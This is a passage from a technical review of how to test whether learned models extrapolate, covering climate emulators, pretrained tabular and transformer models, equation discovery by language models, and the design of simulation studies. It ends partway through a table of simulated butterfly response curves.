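Using relative humidity almost tripled the share of simulations that completed the year, but 87% still failed. Lin and colleagues conclude that researchers still need training data from several climates. Their networks replaced both radiation and convection, whereas those of Germain and colleagues replaced only the heating and moistening from deep convection, so less could go wrong. Lin and colleagues also chose their networks' settings at random, so poor settings may have caused many of the failures.

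Offline scores were a poor guide to these results. In the warmer climate, the networks with wind, ozone and the sun's angle had larger offline errors than those with relative humidity alone, but they completed the year more often. Germain and colleagues found a similar reversal with a design that includes a first network to predict whether convection occurs, which happens in only about 10% of cases. Switching off this step gave the lowest offline error but produced far too much high cloud once the model was running. *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (2026) describes the first decade-long run with a complete learned scheme for cloud droplets and ice, which also showed that good offline scores do not guarantee good behaviour in a running model. The scheme remained stable but did not systematically improve on the conventional one.

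Learned parameterisations can work in a warmer climate without training data from it. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (2025) describes a network trained only with present-day sea temperatures. In a simulation with real geography and the sea 4 °C warmer, it ran stably for ten simulated years and accurately reproduced the changes in atmospheric circulation and extreme rainfall.

Another approach is to use the learned part only where it is reliable. *Beyond the Training Data* (2025) mixes a learned convection scheme with a conventional one according to the learned scheme's confidence. The learned scheme received 67% of the weight on average. This approach avoids extrapolation instead of improving it, so if the confidence estimate drops as it should in conditions unlike the training data, the result there depends mostly on the conventional scheme.

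### Emulators trained on the future they predict

A climate emulator imitates an entire climate model using a small fraction of the computation. For example, it might predict monthly maps of temperature and rainfall from a given path for greenhouse gases and other emissions. Researchers often train emulators on simulations of several future scenarios and test them on another. If the training data include a low-emission and a high-emission future, a test on a scenario in between requires only interpolation, as did the intermediate climates in the study by Rasp and colleagues.

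Navarro, Wolf and colleagues call this data contamination in *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* (2026). They point out that many emulators have already been trained on simulations of future scenarios, so their test scores provide little evidence of how they perform in conditions without precedent in the training data, which climate scientists call no-analog conditions. Training on future scenarios can still make an emulator more useful, but its score is then not evidence that it can extrapolate. Rampal and colleagues make this distinction by classing their test of models trained on both periods as interpolation.

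To avoid contamination, Navarro and colleagues trained three emulators (a U-Net, a ConvLSTM and ClimaX) only on data from 1850–2014. The inputs were carbon dioxide, methane, sulphur dioxide and black carbon (soot). They then tested the emulators on a low-emission and a high-emission future up to 2100. The U-Net processes maps at several levels of detail, and the ConvLSTM combines map processing with an LSTM's memory. ClimaX is a foundation model, a large network first trained on many climate simulations so that others could adapt it. The table shows the change in error from the historical period to the high-emission future, for simulations from two climate models.

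| Emulator | Temperature | Rainfall |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | −3.9% and −2.7% | +7.2% and +4.7% |
| ConvLSTM | −4.6% and −3.4% | +6.7% and +3.5% |
| ClimaX | +8.2% and +6.3% | +8.4% and +6.9% |

ClimaX had the lowest error throughout, but its error grew the most. Navarro and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and stability. They suggest that rainfall is harder to extrapolate than temperature because it depends on thresholds and chance, whereas temperature follows carbon dioxide closely.

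These percentages are weak evidence about extrapolation because all three emulators were inaccurate to begin with. Their errors ranged from 0.8 to 1.1, whereas Navarro and colleagues put those of the best emulators at 0.2 to 0.3. For one climate model, ClimaX's rainfall error rose only from 0.793 to 0.860. But an emulator that has learned little about how emissions affect the climate has little accuracy to lose, so such a small increase does not show that it is robust. The separation was also incomplete for ClimaX, whose original training included historical simulations from the same family of climate models.

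Stanley-Clamp and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require simulating the future climate. They train a model on one season and test it on another, because temperature and humidity change between seasons while the physical laws stay the same. To check whether this is a useful substitute, they trained up to 200 neural networks per region to predict monthly rainfall from a reconstruction of past weather based on observations. In three of four regions, the network designs that predicted the warm season best after training on the cool season also tended to do best on 2019–2025 after training on 1979–1988.

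They then applied the seasonal test to existing designs for learned parameterisations, including five of the best entries in a public competition. Across 336 trained models, errors generally grew with the difference between the training and test seasons. The most robust model was a set of physical formulas for radiation with only 38 adjustable numbers, but it was the least accurate in the season it was fitted to. Splitting a neural network into separate parts for clear and cloudy skies, each with only the relevant inputs, gave a better balance between robustness and accuracy.

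A seasonal test, like holding out the warmest block of data, can show that a model design fails on summer data when it is trained only on other seasons, but it cannot include a summer hotter than any on record.

### What a simulated climate offers over a formula

When Chen and colleagues raised one input by a chosen multiple of its range, they also had to decide how the other inputs would change. In a climate simulation, the physical equations determine this. As the planet warms, temperature, humidity and cloud height change together, and the tropics move outside the old range long before the middle latitudes do. This pattern made training on a warm climate much more useful than training on a cold one. A climate simulation also allows a model's errors to affect its later inputs, which a single formula cannot do.

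A drawback of cloud simulations is that nobody can write down the true response function. Reimers and colleagues could trace the errors in their photosynthesis test to factors that level off, because those factors were in their formula. Researchers using a cloud simulation can only run it and record the conditions that arise, and each new climate requires another computationally intensive run. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues found that tests of learned climate models typically cover three or fewer scenarios. In many of these scenarios, the sea warms by the same amount everywhere, which does not happen in real climate change.

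O'Gorman and Dwyer used a ground truth that lies between the two. Their conventional parameterisation is complicated, but it gives one answer for any column of air, including columns that never occur in the simulation. They could therefore have tested the random forest on any combination of temperature and humidity.

In more detailed simulations, the inputs do not fully determine the outcome. The same average conditions over a large cell can accompany different patterns of cloud, or different rainfall in a particular valley. Rasp and colleagues suspect that this is partly why their network's predictions were too smooth near the surface, where much of the variation is chaotic. Some of the error is therefore unavoidable, but researchers cannot calculate how much, whereas they can for a virtual species with a known probability of presence. They instead use a model trained in the warmer climate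 as the benchmark, but it has avoidable errors of its own. The ratio of 1.2 for the transformed inputs shows that training in the wrong climate lost little accuracy, but it does not show that the predictions were close to the best possible.

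## Do large pretrained models extrapolate known functions?

In most of the tests so far, researchers fitted a model to data from the system it had to predict. TabPFN-3.5, which came closest to the simulated forest biomass of 2060, instead uses in-context prediction. It receives example pairs of inputs and outputs, (x₁, f(x₁)), (x₂, f(x₂)) and so on, followed by a new input x, and estimates f(x) without changing its weights. It can do this because its developers pretrained it, adjusting its weights on a huge number of other tasks.

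In tests from 2025 and 2026, pretrained models for tabular data usually predict known functions well between the examples, but their predictions flatten out beyond the examples' range. Language models that write down an equation can extrapolate almost perfectly if the equation is right, but they may have memorized it during pretraining.

### Three ways to be outside the training conditions

Suppose a model's pretraining consisted entirely of straight lines, with inputs between −10 and 30. A user then gives it counts of the invented butterfly, whose numbers either keep rising (f) or fall above 12 °C (g). The prediction can be an extrapolation in three senses:

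- **Outside the range of the examples.** The examples run from 2 to 12 °C, the truth is f, and the user asks about 16 °C. Pretraining covered inputs of 16 and functions like f, but no example is that warm.
- **Outside the pretraining inputs.** The user enters the same temperatures in Fahrenheit, so the examples run from 36 to 54, and asks about 45. The new input lies between the examples and the truth is still a straight line, but pretraining included no inputs that large.
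- **Outside the pretraining functions.** The examples run from 2 to 20 °C, the truth is g, and the user asks about 15 °C. Every input is familiar, but no function in pretraining had a peak.

A user can check for the first problem by looking at the examples, but needs to know what was in the pretraining data to check for the other two.

### Transformers pretrained on simulated functions

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) controlled the pretraining data by simulating it. They trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on 32 million different linear functions of 20 inputs, w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀. They drew the inputs and the coefficients w from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

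Without noise, 20 examples are enough for least squares to find all 20 coefficients exactly. The transformer's squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, scaled so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1. The transformer cannot have reached these errors by recalling a function from pretraining, because even the closest of the 32 million pretraining functions would have given an error of about 0.2.

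The researchers then changed the test conditions. The table gives the squared error after 40 examples.

| Change | Squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 |
| Signs of the inputs fixed in the examples, random in the new case | 0.004 |
| Coefficients three times as large | 0.028 |
| Inputs twice as large | 0.043 |
| Inputs three times as large | 0.58 |
| Inputs a third as large | 0.30 |

The change of signs puts the new case outside the range of the examples but within the range of the pretraining inputs, and it did little harm. Xu and colleagues found that ordinary ReLU networks extrapolate badly when the training inputs all have one sign. The transformer avoided this problem, probably because its pretraining covered every direction and contained only linear functions, so it had not learned any other kind of function that it could apply instead.

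Changing the size of the inputs did far more damage, and shrinking them was almost as harmful as enlarging them. The shrunken cases are novel combinations, because each small value is common in pretraining but 20 of them rarely occur together. A pretraining case has about a 3 in 10 million chance of being as close to zero overall as a typical shrunken one.

Garg and colleagues also tested a transformer pretrained on small ReLU networks on linear functions. Its error fell to 0.01 after 100 examples. This is a mild test of unfamiliar functions, since a ReLU network can reproduce a linear function exactly.

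Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, ran a harder test. They pretrained a transformer of the same size on about a billion simulated sequences, half from straight lines and half from cosine waves. Given examples from either family, the model identified the family and predicted well. They then tested it on sums of a line and a wave. Its predictions were reasonable when one of the two dominated, but erratic when both contributed substantially. The inputs came from the same distribution as before, so only the family of functions was new.

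They also varied the frequency of the waves. Pretraining frequencies averaged 1, and fewer than 1 in 10 million were below 0.01 or above 5. The transformer handled uncommon frequencies but failed on those that were almost absent from pretraining. The evidence for these failures is plots for individual sets of examples, which don't show how often the failures happen.

More varied pretraining can make a model more general. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on increasingly diverse sets of linear functions. Beyond a certain diversity, the transformers switched from a solution that worked only for functions like those in pretraining to one that worked for all the linear functions in the task space. Similar transitions occurred with nonlinear functions.

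### Why the generator matters for TabPFN

TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, a network pretrained to make predictions from any table of inputs and outcomes. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) explain in *TabPFN* that the model's second version learned from about 130 million simulated datasets. A generator creates a network of causes and effects, links them with small neural networks or decision trees, and samples a table of cases from that network. During pretraining, the model receives some rows with their outcomes and predicts the outcomes of the rest.

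If this worked perfectly, the model would average the predictions of every function the generator can produce, weighted by how often the generator produces each function and how well that function fits the examples. Suppose the generator produces f nine times as often as g. Both fit the butterfly counts up to 12 °C equally well, so the odds stay at nine to one. At 16 °C, f gives 32 and g gives 16, so the prediction is 0.9 × 32 + 0.1 × 16 = 30.4. The generator's designers have therefore in effect chosen how the model extrapolates, perhaps unintentionally.

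TabPFN's pretraining involves little extrapolation. *From Tables to Time* (2025) points out that pretraining for the second version splits each simulated table at random into visible and hidden rows, so the hidden outcomes usually lie within the range of the visible ones. With a single input and 100 visible rows, the chance that a hidden row's input falls outside the visible range is 2/101, or about 2%, and it will rarely fall far outside.

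Zhang and colleagues tested the second version on known functions of one input. They gave it 31 noisy points between −1 and 1 and asked for predictions from −4.5 to 4.5. Beyond the points, its predictions stayed near the last observed outcome, whereas those of a Gaussian process returned to its prior mean of zero. The table shows how often the models' 95% intervals contained new outcomes outside the range of the examples, with the intervals' average width in brackets.

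| True function | TabPFN | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| x | 98% (5.9) | 72% (2.0) |
| x² | 68% (11.9) | 8% (1.9) |
| 0 below zero, 1 from zero up | 99.8% (3.8) | 99.8% (2.4) |

TabPFN's intervals for the straight line were about 15 times as wide outside the range of the examples as inside it, which was a useful warning even though the central prediction was wrong. The intervals were an inadequate warning for the quadratic function, which reaches 20 at the edge of the test.

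Repeating patterns are also difficult. *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (2025) found no evidence that TabPFN detects them in simple classification tasks. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (September 2026) gave newer models 200 exact points from the first 2 time units of a damped oscillation, a swing that gradually dies out, and asked for predictions up to time 6. All the models' predictions settled to a constant within about half a swing. One model, TabICLv2, did produce wave-like bands in its range of likely values, which the paper calls encouraging but does not count as periodic extrapolation.

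Developers can change the generator. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes simulated tables in which the test rows come from a different group than the training rows, as when a model must predict for a new hospital. This should expose the model to more unfamiliar cases, although a new group may still fall within the old range. In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed only the generator of a similar model and raised its Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons, by 228 points on regression tasks. The gain was on ordinary benchmarks, so it confirms that the generator matters but does not show better extrapolation.

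### The ecosystem model under a changed climate

In the November 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, TabPFN-3.5 received 45,540 simulated forests from the present climate as examples. Carbon dioxide at the test sites was 411 to 442 parts per million in the last present-day year and rose to 643 by 2060 in the high-emission scenario, so the new cases were outside the range of the examples.

TabPFN-3.5 had the lowest error of the three models for tree height, biomass, soil carbon and leaf area in that scenario, but the LSTM was better for all three carbon flows. With low emissions, no model was best overall. The predicted gains in biomass, in kilograms of carbon per square metre, show a more serious problem.

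| | Low emissions | High emissions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated forests | 1.4 | 2.3 | +0.9 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

People use such emulators to compare scenarios, and here the model with the smallest biomass error got the direction of the difference wrong.

In *A Niche in the Machine*, Dinnage and Warren (2026) fine-tuned TabPFN on species distribution data and compared it with established methods on 226 real species. On spatially separate test data, TabPFN's average AUC was 0.699, compared with 0.656 to 0.683 for the other methods. New places can have familiar climates, so this result is weak evidence of how well TabPFN predicts in climates outside the range of its training data.

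### Forecasts that shrink the trend

Time-series foundation models predict the next values of a series from its past values, so their new inputs, which are future times, always lie outside the range of the examples. Some of these models learn from simulated data. *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026) pretrained models only on simulated series and obtained good forecasts on a varied set of benchmarks.

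Large pretrained models can forecast well on average without continuing trends. *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win* (July 2026) examined 1,728 forecasts for 36 real series and added a controlled test on simulated ones. The foundation models forecast better than classical methods on average but extended trends less. They had a clear advantage where the trend was weak and were only competitive where it was strong. The paper recommends classical methods for series with a strong, clear trend.

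A model can sensibly forecast a weaker trend than the one in its data. If half of all series that have been rising by 2 a year continue to do so and the other half level off, the best single forecast is a rise of 1 a year, although it will be wrong for every series. In a test on a function that keeps rising by 2 a year, that forecast looks like a failure to extrapolate.

### Close predictions and exact rules

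In *TabularMath*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models find the rule behind a table or only its general trend. They turned 114 math problems into programs that compute an answer from varying inputs. One illustration is the price of an item after a discount and tax, p(1 − d)(1 + t). In the main test, each model received the 102 rows with the lowest answers as examples and had to predict the answers for the 26 rows with the highest. Almost all the held-out answers were higher than any in the examples, but in most cases each main input stayed within the range the examples covered.

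The table shows results for the 100 problems from GSM8K, a public collection of school-level word problems. A prediction counts as exact if it rounds to the right whole number.

| Method | Exact, random rows | Exact, highest answers | Median R², highest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 39.5% | 7.8% | 0.76 |
| Random forest | 4.6% | 0.0% | −4.30 |
| Quadratic polynomial | 42.0% | 38.0% | 0.94 |
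| Symbolic regression (PySR) | 81.9% | 76.1% | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 49.6% | 39.2% | −1.25 |

TabPFN-2.5 followed the trend better than the other tabular models, all of which had a negative median R², but it rarely found the exact answer. With 16 times as many rows, the share of answers it got exactly right rose from 39.5% to 62.0% on random rows, but only from 7.8% to 8.2% on the highest answers.

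Exactness is a strict standard. If the answers have a standard deviation of 100, a model that is always off by 1 has an R² of 0.9999 and no exact answers. Such a model would serve an ecologist with noisy counts very well, but a shop could not use it to compute prices.

The comparison also favours symbolic regression. PySR searched for formulas made of addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, rounding down and absolute values, which suit school arithmetic. It received only the main inputs, while the tabular models received about 45 columns on average, many derived from those inputs. Still, PySR's success proves that the examples usually contained enough information to recover the rule. On 13 harder competition problems, no method got more than 18.3% of the highest answers exactly right.

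GPT-OSS-120B, a language model that received the same tables as text, tended to succeed or fail completely. It answered every new row correctly in 32 problems and no new rows correctly in 49. When it failed, its errors were large, which explains the negative R². The prompts included the column names and a label identifying the problem as part of GSM8K, so the model may have solved some problems by recalling the original word problem. The test cannot separate these successes from those based on the numbers.

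### Equations proposed by language models

Researchers can also have a language model propose an equation instead of making the prediction itself. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes one such system, LLM-SR. The language model writes candidate formulas as short programs, a numerical method fits their constants to the data, and the formulas' scores guide the next round of candidates.

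*Foundation models for equation discovery in high energy physics* (2025) compared LLM-SR with PySR on a known law for the angles at which certain particles emerge. Both received data from only part of the range. LLM-SR found the correct law. In several runs, PySR found a complicated fraction that fitted the data but was inaccurate outside their range. It is unclear whether LLM-SR inferred the law from the data, because its language model may have recalled a published formula. Recalling the law would still be useful to a physicist who wants accurate predictions.

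LLM-SRBench, a collection of 239 problems, is meant to make recall harder. *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) describes its two methods for creating problems. The first solves a known equation for one of its inputs. For example, the fertiliser curve y = 10x/(x + 2) becomes x = 2y/(10 − y). The second, which produced 128 of the problems, combines familiar terms with invented ones. Early systems found the exact equation in only a minority of cases.

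A newer system does much better at matching the numerical values, which is easier than finding the exact equation. *Coupled Harness–Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery* (October 2026) tested it on 129 of these tasks. On the looser of two accuracy criteria, it succeeded in 79.1% of tasks within the original input range and in 85.3% after the range was shifted.

These scores don't show that extrapolation is easier, because they use relative error and the shifted range contained fewer values close to zero. Missing the truth by 0.01 is an error of 1,000% if the true value is 0.001 but only 0.1% if it is 10. When the researchers left out the worst 5% of predictions, the two scores were almost equal, at 96.1% and 95.4%, as we would expect if most of the formulas are right or very nearly right.

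### Why the functions must be new

*LLM-ACES* (June 2026) measured how much familiar variable names help a language model recover equations from data. It used 63 systems of equations that describe change over time, many of them well known. Qwen3-32B recovered 17 systems exactly with the original names, but only 2 with generic labels such as x₀ and x₁. Part of the difference could reflect legitimate use of context, since knowing that a variable is a population suggests plausible forms of growth. Even so, the score with the original names overstates what the model can infer from numbers alone.

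Developers of language models rarely publish all their pretraining data, so a tester usually cannot check whether the data included a given function. The fertiliser curve, for example, has the same form as the Michaelis–Menten equation, which appears in biochemistry textbooks. A language model that produced this formula when given data for doses from 0 to 4 would correctly predict growth at a dose of 20, but nobody could tell whether it had inferred the formula from those data or reproduced it from its pretraining data. Climate emulators pose the same problem when their pretraining includes simulated futures, but researchers can often identify the simulations used.

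Rearranging a known equation only partly prevents a model from recalling it. *A-SR* (August 2026) warns that the rearranged equation can still contain recognisable pieces of the original, and that the problem description can give further clues. *SR-Scientist* (2025) found that the error was sufficiently small after the first round on nearly half the problems in one dataset, which suggested memorisation. *LLM-PDESR* (July 2026) therefore built five new equations from known physical and biological processes, in forms that do not appear in standard textbooks.

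A model cannot recall a test function that was created after its pretraining and kept private until the test, but the function may still belong to a familiar family. In the main experiment by Garg and colleagues, every test function was new, yet all of them were linear, like those in pretraining. New coefficients can therefore test whether a model infers a particular function from the examples, but testing it on an unfamiliar family also requires a new form. If the pretraining data are secret, the tester can choose a form that the model is unlikely to have seen, but cannot be certain that the model hasn't seen it.

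## What makes a simulated test informative?

A model's results on a simulated test can reflect things other than its ability to extrapolate, and the test's design determines which of these can be ruled out. A pretrained model might do well because it recalled the answer, which can be ruled out by using a test function it cannot have seen. Any model might do well because the simulated truth happens to have the shape the model assumes, or badly because it never fitted the training data well.

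*Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2019) presents a widely used planning scheme called ADEMP, which stands for aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands, methods and performance measures. The aim is the question to answer. The data-generating mechanism includes the true response function, the inputs and the observation model. An estimand is a quantity to estimate, such as the effect of a drug, but in an extrapolation test the target is a set of predictions. The methods are the models under comparison, and the performance measures are the scores. Researchers who write all this down before running the simulations will find it harder to pick a true function or a score that favours the model they prefer.

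### More than one truth

Morris and colleagues simulated a clinical trial of 500 patients to compare three ways to estimate how much a treatment lowers the death rate. The simplest method assumes that the underlying rate stays constant over time. When the simulated rate was constant, all three methods gave nearly the same, nearly unbiased estimates. When it rose over time, the simplest method underestimated the effect by about 10%, while the other two stayed close to the truth. Simulating only a constant rate would have given no reason to prefer the other two methods.

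The choice of simulated truth can reverse a study's conclusion. Meynard and colleagues simulated a species along a smooth temperature gradient and tested whether models predicted its distribution better on a fine or a coarse grid. When the species occupied every cell above a suitability threshold, accuracy measured by AUC was almost perfect and was highest on the finest grid. When a random draw decided whether the species occupied each cell, AUC was lowest on the finest grid and rose with cell size.

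An extrapolation test needs to include at least linear, saturating, hump-shaped and threshold responses, because the best way to extend a curve beyond the data depends on the shape of the true response, as the fertiliser example showed.

Another way to avoid favouring one model is to generate data from each model in turn. In *Empirical analyses and simulations showed that different machine and statistical learning methods*, Austin, Harrell and colleagues (2022) fitted six models to the discharge blood pressure of patients hospitalised for a heart attack or heart failure. They used each fitted model to simulate new blood pressures for the real patients 1,000 times, then applied all six methods to the simulated data. Most methods did best, or close to it, on data generated by their own model. The neural network, which had a single small hidden layer, did worse than the other five even on data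 generated by a neural network, which is stronger evidence against it than doing worse on data generated by another model. *A scoping methodological review of simulation studies comparing statistical and machine learning* (2022) describes the same strategy as a way to keep a comparison fair.

This strategy can mislead in an extrapolation test, because the fitted model also supplies the "true" values beyond its own data. A fitted random forest is constant there, so if it serves as the truth, other tree-based models will seem to extrapolate well. Austin and colleagues tested on patients from a later period who were broadly similar to the earlier ones, so this probably had little effect on their results. For novel conditions, researchers should choose the shape of the truth deliberately. The software package *virtualspecies*, which Meynard and colleagues review, can centre a species' niche on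 a climate that doesn't exist today but will under a given scenario.

### When the model already has the formula

If a model fits the same formula that generated the data, its success shows mainly that the program works. Lotterhos and colleagues call this verification, as distinct from evaluation. The linear model in Chen and colleagues' collinearity experiment obviously had this advantage. Any linear model with squared terms had it less obviously in Qiao and colleagues' comparison, because the niches were spherical.

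Verification is still a necessary first step. In *A practical guide to understanding and validating complex models using data simulations*, DiRenzo, Hanks and Miller (2023) found 23 recent papers that proposed a new model, estimation technique or software package. Only five showed that their code could recover known values from simulated data. Without such a check, a programming error can look like poor extrapolation. Statisticians usually describe a normal distribution by its variance, but some software expects the standard deviation, which Morris and colleagues mention as a common source of error. A programmer who wants a variance of 4 and enters 4 gets a variance of 16. A trial run with a variance of 1 would not expose the mistake, because the standard deviation is then also 1.

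Researchers can also use the generating formula as a best-case reference, provided they label it as one. They fit it to the same data as the other models, estimating only its coefficients. Its error then shows how well someone who knew the right form could have predicted. This error can be large, for example when a hump peaks beyond the training range, because the data may contain little information about where the peak is. In such cases, a flexible model's error should not be attributed entirely to the model.

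Lotterhos and colleagues similarly recommend comparing the variation a method explains with the most an ideal method could explain. A method that explains 10% of the variation looks weak if that maximum is 50%, but nearly perfect if it is 11%. They knew of no evaluation in their field that calculated this maximum. Comparing a model with a simple baseline, such as always predicting the average training outcome, shows whether it predicts better than it would by ignoring its inputs.

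### Changing one thing at a time

A drop in accuracy under new conditions is hard to interpret if several things changed at once. Suppose researchers train a model on data where warm places are dry, then add 4 °C to every test place. Some places are now warmer than any in the training data, but many also have new combinations of temperature and rainfall. The researchers can isolate the effect of range by training on places where the two inputs are uncorrelated, and the effect of combinations by keeping both inputs within their training ranges. They should also test shifts of several sizes in both directions, since a model that predicts well under 4 °C of warming may fail under 8 °C of warming or 4 °C of cooling.

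Lotterhos and colleagues call such matched settings "contrasting cases." In a study of methods for finding genes under selection, Lotterhos and Whitlock simulated populations with different histories but the same average genetic difference between them. To keep that average equal, they had to vary how far individuals moved or how large the local populations were. So holding one property of the data fixed can require changing other settings of the simulation.

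Every test also needs an interpolation control, a set of new cases from the training conditions. If a model's error is 5 in both the control and the novel conditions, it fits badly but gets no worse when it extrapolates. A model whose error rises from 1 to 4 is more accurate in both conditions, but it extrapolates worse relative to its fit. The novel conditions may also be harder for any model to predict, which is why Stanley-Clamp and colleagues compare the error with that of a model trained in those conditions.

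The effect of one factor can depend on the level of another. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, for example, collinearity shift mattered less as novelty grew. Detecting this requires varying the factors together, as in a factorial design, which tests every combination of levels. With eight levels of one factor and five of another, that means 40 combinations, compared with 12 if each factor varies alone from a common starting point. When 40 is too many, Morris and colleagues suggest running the 12, using them to predict the result with both factors at their highest level, and then running that combination to check the prediction.

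The number of possible settings grows quickly as factors are added. Four factors with ten levels each give 10,000 settings. A Latin hypercube can cover the same space with as few as ten by using each level of each factor exactly once. Ten would be too few to separate the factors' effects well, but a few hundred spread this way may be enough.

### Realistic inputs and imperfect surveys

Invented inputs are easy to control but may lack the correlations that cause trouble in practice. A common solution, called plasmode simulation, is to take the inputs from real records and simulate only the outcome, as Austin and colleagues did. *Comparing variable and feature selection strategies for prediction* (2025) describes a plan to do the same for transplant patients. The researcher still has to choose the rule that generates the outcome, and that choice can be wrong. *Simulation study to evaluate when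 Plasmode simulation is superior to parametric simulation* (2025) examines how such errors affect the ranking of methods with both real and invented inputs.

Real datasets also contain inputs that have no effect, so a model given only relevant inputs has an easier task than it would in practice. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Study becomes insight*, simulated the number of species across an imaginary world. The number depended on temperature (a hump-shaped curve, weight 0.6), rainfall (a rising S-curve, weight 0.3) and fire (a falling S-curve, weight 0.1). Two further inputs had no effect but were partly correlated with the others. When random forests and boosted trees were also given these two inputs, their partial dependence plots matched the true curves much less reliably. Larger samples helped little until the researchers removed the irrelevant inputs. A model that relies on such inputs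 can predict poorly when the correlations between inputs change (collinearity shift).

Nonsense inputs provide an even stricter check. Lotterhos and colleagues describe how *Paintings predict the distribution of species* used classical paintings, stretched over the map of Europe, to predict where species live. The paintings sometimes predicted better than real environmental variables. If a nonsense input improves a model's score, that score cannot show that the model has found a real cause.

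Leaving out the observation model makes the task too easy in another way. Suppose the true number of butterflies is 20 at every temperature, but observers notice 80% of them at 2 °C and only 40% at 12 °C, because the insects fly faster in warm weather. The expected count falls from 16 to 8. A straight line through these counts reaches zero at 22 °C, so the model predicts that warming will wipe out a species whose numbers don't depend on temperature. This error could not occur if the simulated counts were perfect.

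The *mrangr* package (Markowska, Wawrzynowicz and Kuczyński, 2026) simulates whole communities of interacting species on a map. The user sets how many individuals of each species the environment could support in each cell. The simulation raises or lowers these numbers according to which other species are present, and individuals spread between cells. A "Virtual ecologist" module then simulates a survey of part of the map, including detection errors, so the researcher has both the true numbers and the flawed records. The researcher can use these to test whether a model recovers a species' response to climate when competitors keep it out of suitable places. Such a test is most useful after simpler ones, because a failure in a complicated community has many possible causes.

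### Scores and fitted curves

In a simulation, researchers can compare predictions with the expected outcome instead of a noisy observation of it. Noise can hide large differences between models. Suppose two models have root mean square errors of 1 and 2 relative to the expected outcome, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. Measured against noisy outcomes, their errors are √(1 + 25) ≈ 5.10 and √(4 + 25) ≈ 5.39, so the second model's error looks only 6% larger instead of twice as large.

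The root mean square error does not show whether predictions are too high or too low. It is 3 for a model that is always 3 too low, and also for one that is 3 too high half the time and 3 too low the other half. Only the first model would badly underestimate the total population. The average signed error distinguishes the two, but it cannot replace the root mean square error because it is zero for the second model, even though each of that model's predictions is off by 3.

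Even together, the two scores can mislead if the test covers too few points, because a wrong curve may cross the true one at those points. Plotting the fitted and true curves together over the whole range reveals these chance crossings. When the model has several inputs, researchers can use the inflated response curves of Zurell and colleagues.

### Modellers who do not know the truth

A researcher who knows that the true relationship is hump-shaped may unintentionally choose settings that produce a hump. Lotterhos and colleagues recommend that one person simulate the data without knowing which methods will be tested on them, and that another tune the methods without knowing the truth. None of the 37 evaluations they reviewed reported doing both. Reimers and colleagues partly blinded their four modellers by hiding the identity of the inputs.

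Unequal tuning is a related problem. Developers of a new method often tune it carefully but run its competitors with default settings. A fair comparison requires tuning every model with the same effort, using only the training data.

Researchers should also decide in advance what to do when a model fails to produce an answer. Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues (2024) warn in *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* that dropping one method's failures can make it look better than other methods. Suppose two methods each have an error of 1 on the easy 80% of datasets and 5 on the hard 20%, for an average of 1.8. If one of them crashes on half of the hard datasets and the researcher ignores those runs, its average falls to 1.44. Only 19 of the 100 simulation studies that Siepe and colleagues reviewed reported whether their methods always produced a result.

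### How many runs are enough?

Each run of a simulation draws new places, new random outcomes and, for some models, new starting weights, so the error varies from run to run. The average error over n runs has a standard error of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation between runs. If s is 0.4, a standard error of 0.01 requires (0.4/0.01)², or 1,600 runs. Halving the standard error to 0.005 would take 6,400 runs.

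Comparing models takes fewer runs if every model receives the same simulated datasets, because an unusually difficult dataset then affects all of them. Suppose two models' errors each have a standard deviation of 0.4 and have a correlation of 0.9 across shared datasets. The difference between the errors then has a standard deviation of 0.18, so 320 runs are enough to estimate the mean difference with a standard error of 0.01. With separate datasets, the same precision would take 3,200 runs for each model.

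An informative simulated test needs multiple runs as well as many test points. If researchers fit one model and test it at 1,600 places, all the errors come from the same fitted curve, which may be unusually accurate by chance. The test also needs more than one true response function, because additional runs make the result for one function more precise but provide no information about another.

Lotterhos and colleagues recommend reporting both the standard error, which describes how well the researchers know the average, and the standard deviation, which describes what a user can expect from a single dataset. If the average error is 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4, a user's own error will probably be between 1.2 and 2.8, however many runs the researchers did. In the review by Morris and colleagues, 93 of 100 simulation studies did not mention the standard errors of their results, and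 only 4 of the 87 that stated their number of runs justified it. Siepe and colleagues found that 77 of 100 psychology studies reported no uncertainty.

### A complete design

The following design tests which of five common models best predicts the invented butterfly's numbers in new conditions when nobody knows the shape of its response. The models are linear regression, an additive model with natural splines, a random forest, a Gaussian process with a constant prior mean, and a ReLU network.

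In each simulated truth, the expected number of butterflies is the sum of a temperature part and a rainfall part. The temperature part has five versions, all of which equal 24 at 12 °C, the edge of the training range. The table gives their values at 16 and 20 °C, and the errors of two idealised models that are exactly right up to 12 °C. Above 12 °C, one model stays at 24 and the other continues with the slope it had at 12 °C.

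| Temperature part (T in °C) | Truth at 16 and 20 °C | Error if constant | Error if slope continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: 12 + T | 28.0, 32.0 | 4.0, 8.0 | 0, 0 |
| Saturating: 30 − 6 × 2^((12 − T)/8) | 25.8, 27.0 | 1.8, 3.0 | 0.3, 1.2 |
| Hump, peak at 10 °C: 26 exp(−(T − 10)²/50) | 12.7, 3.5 | 11.3, 20.5 | 3.7, 5.1 |
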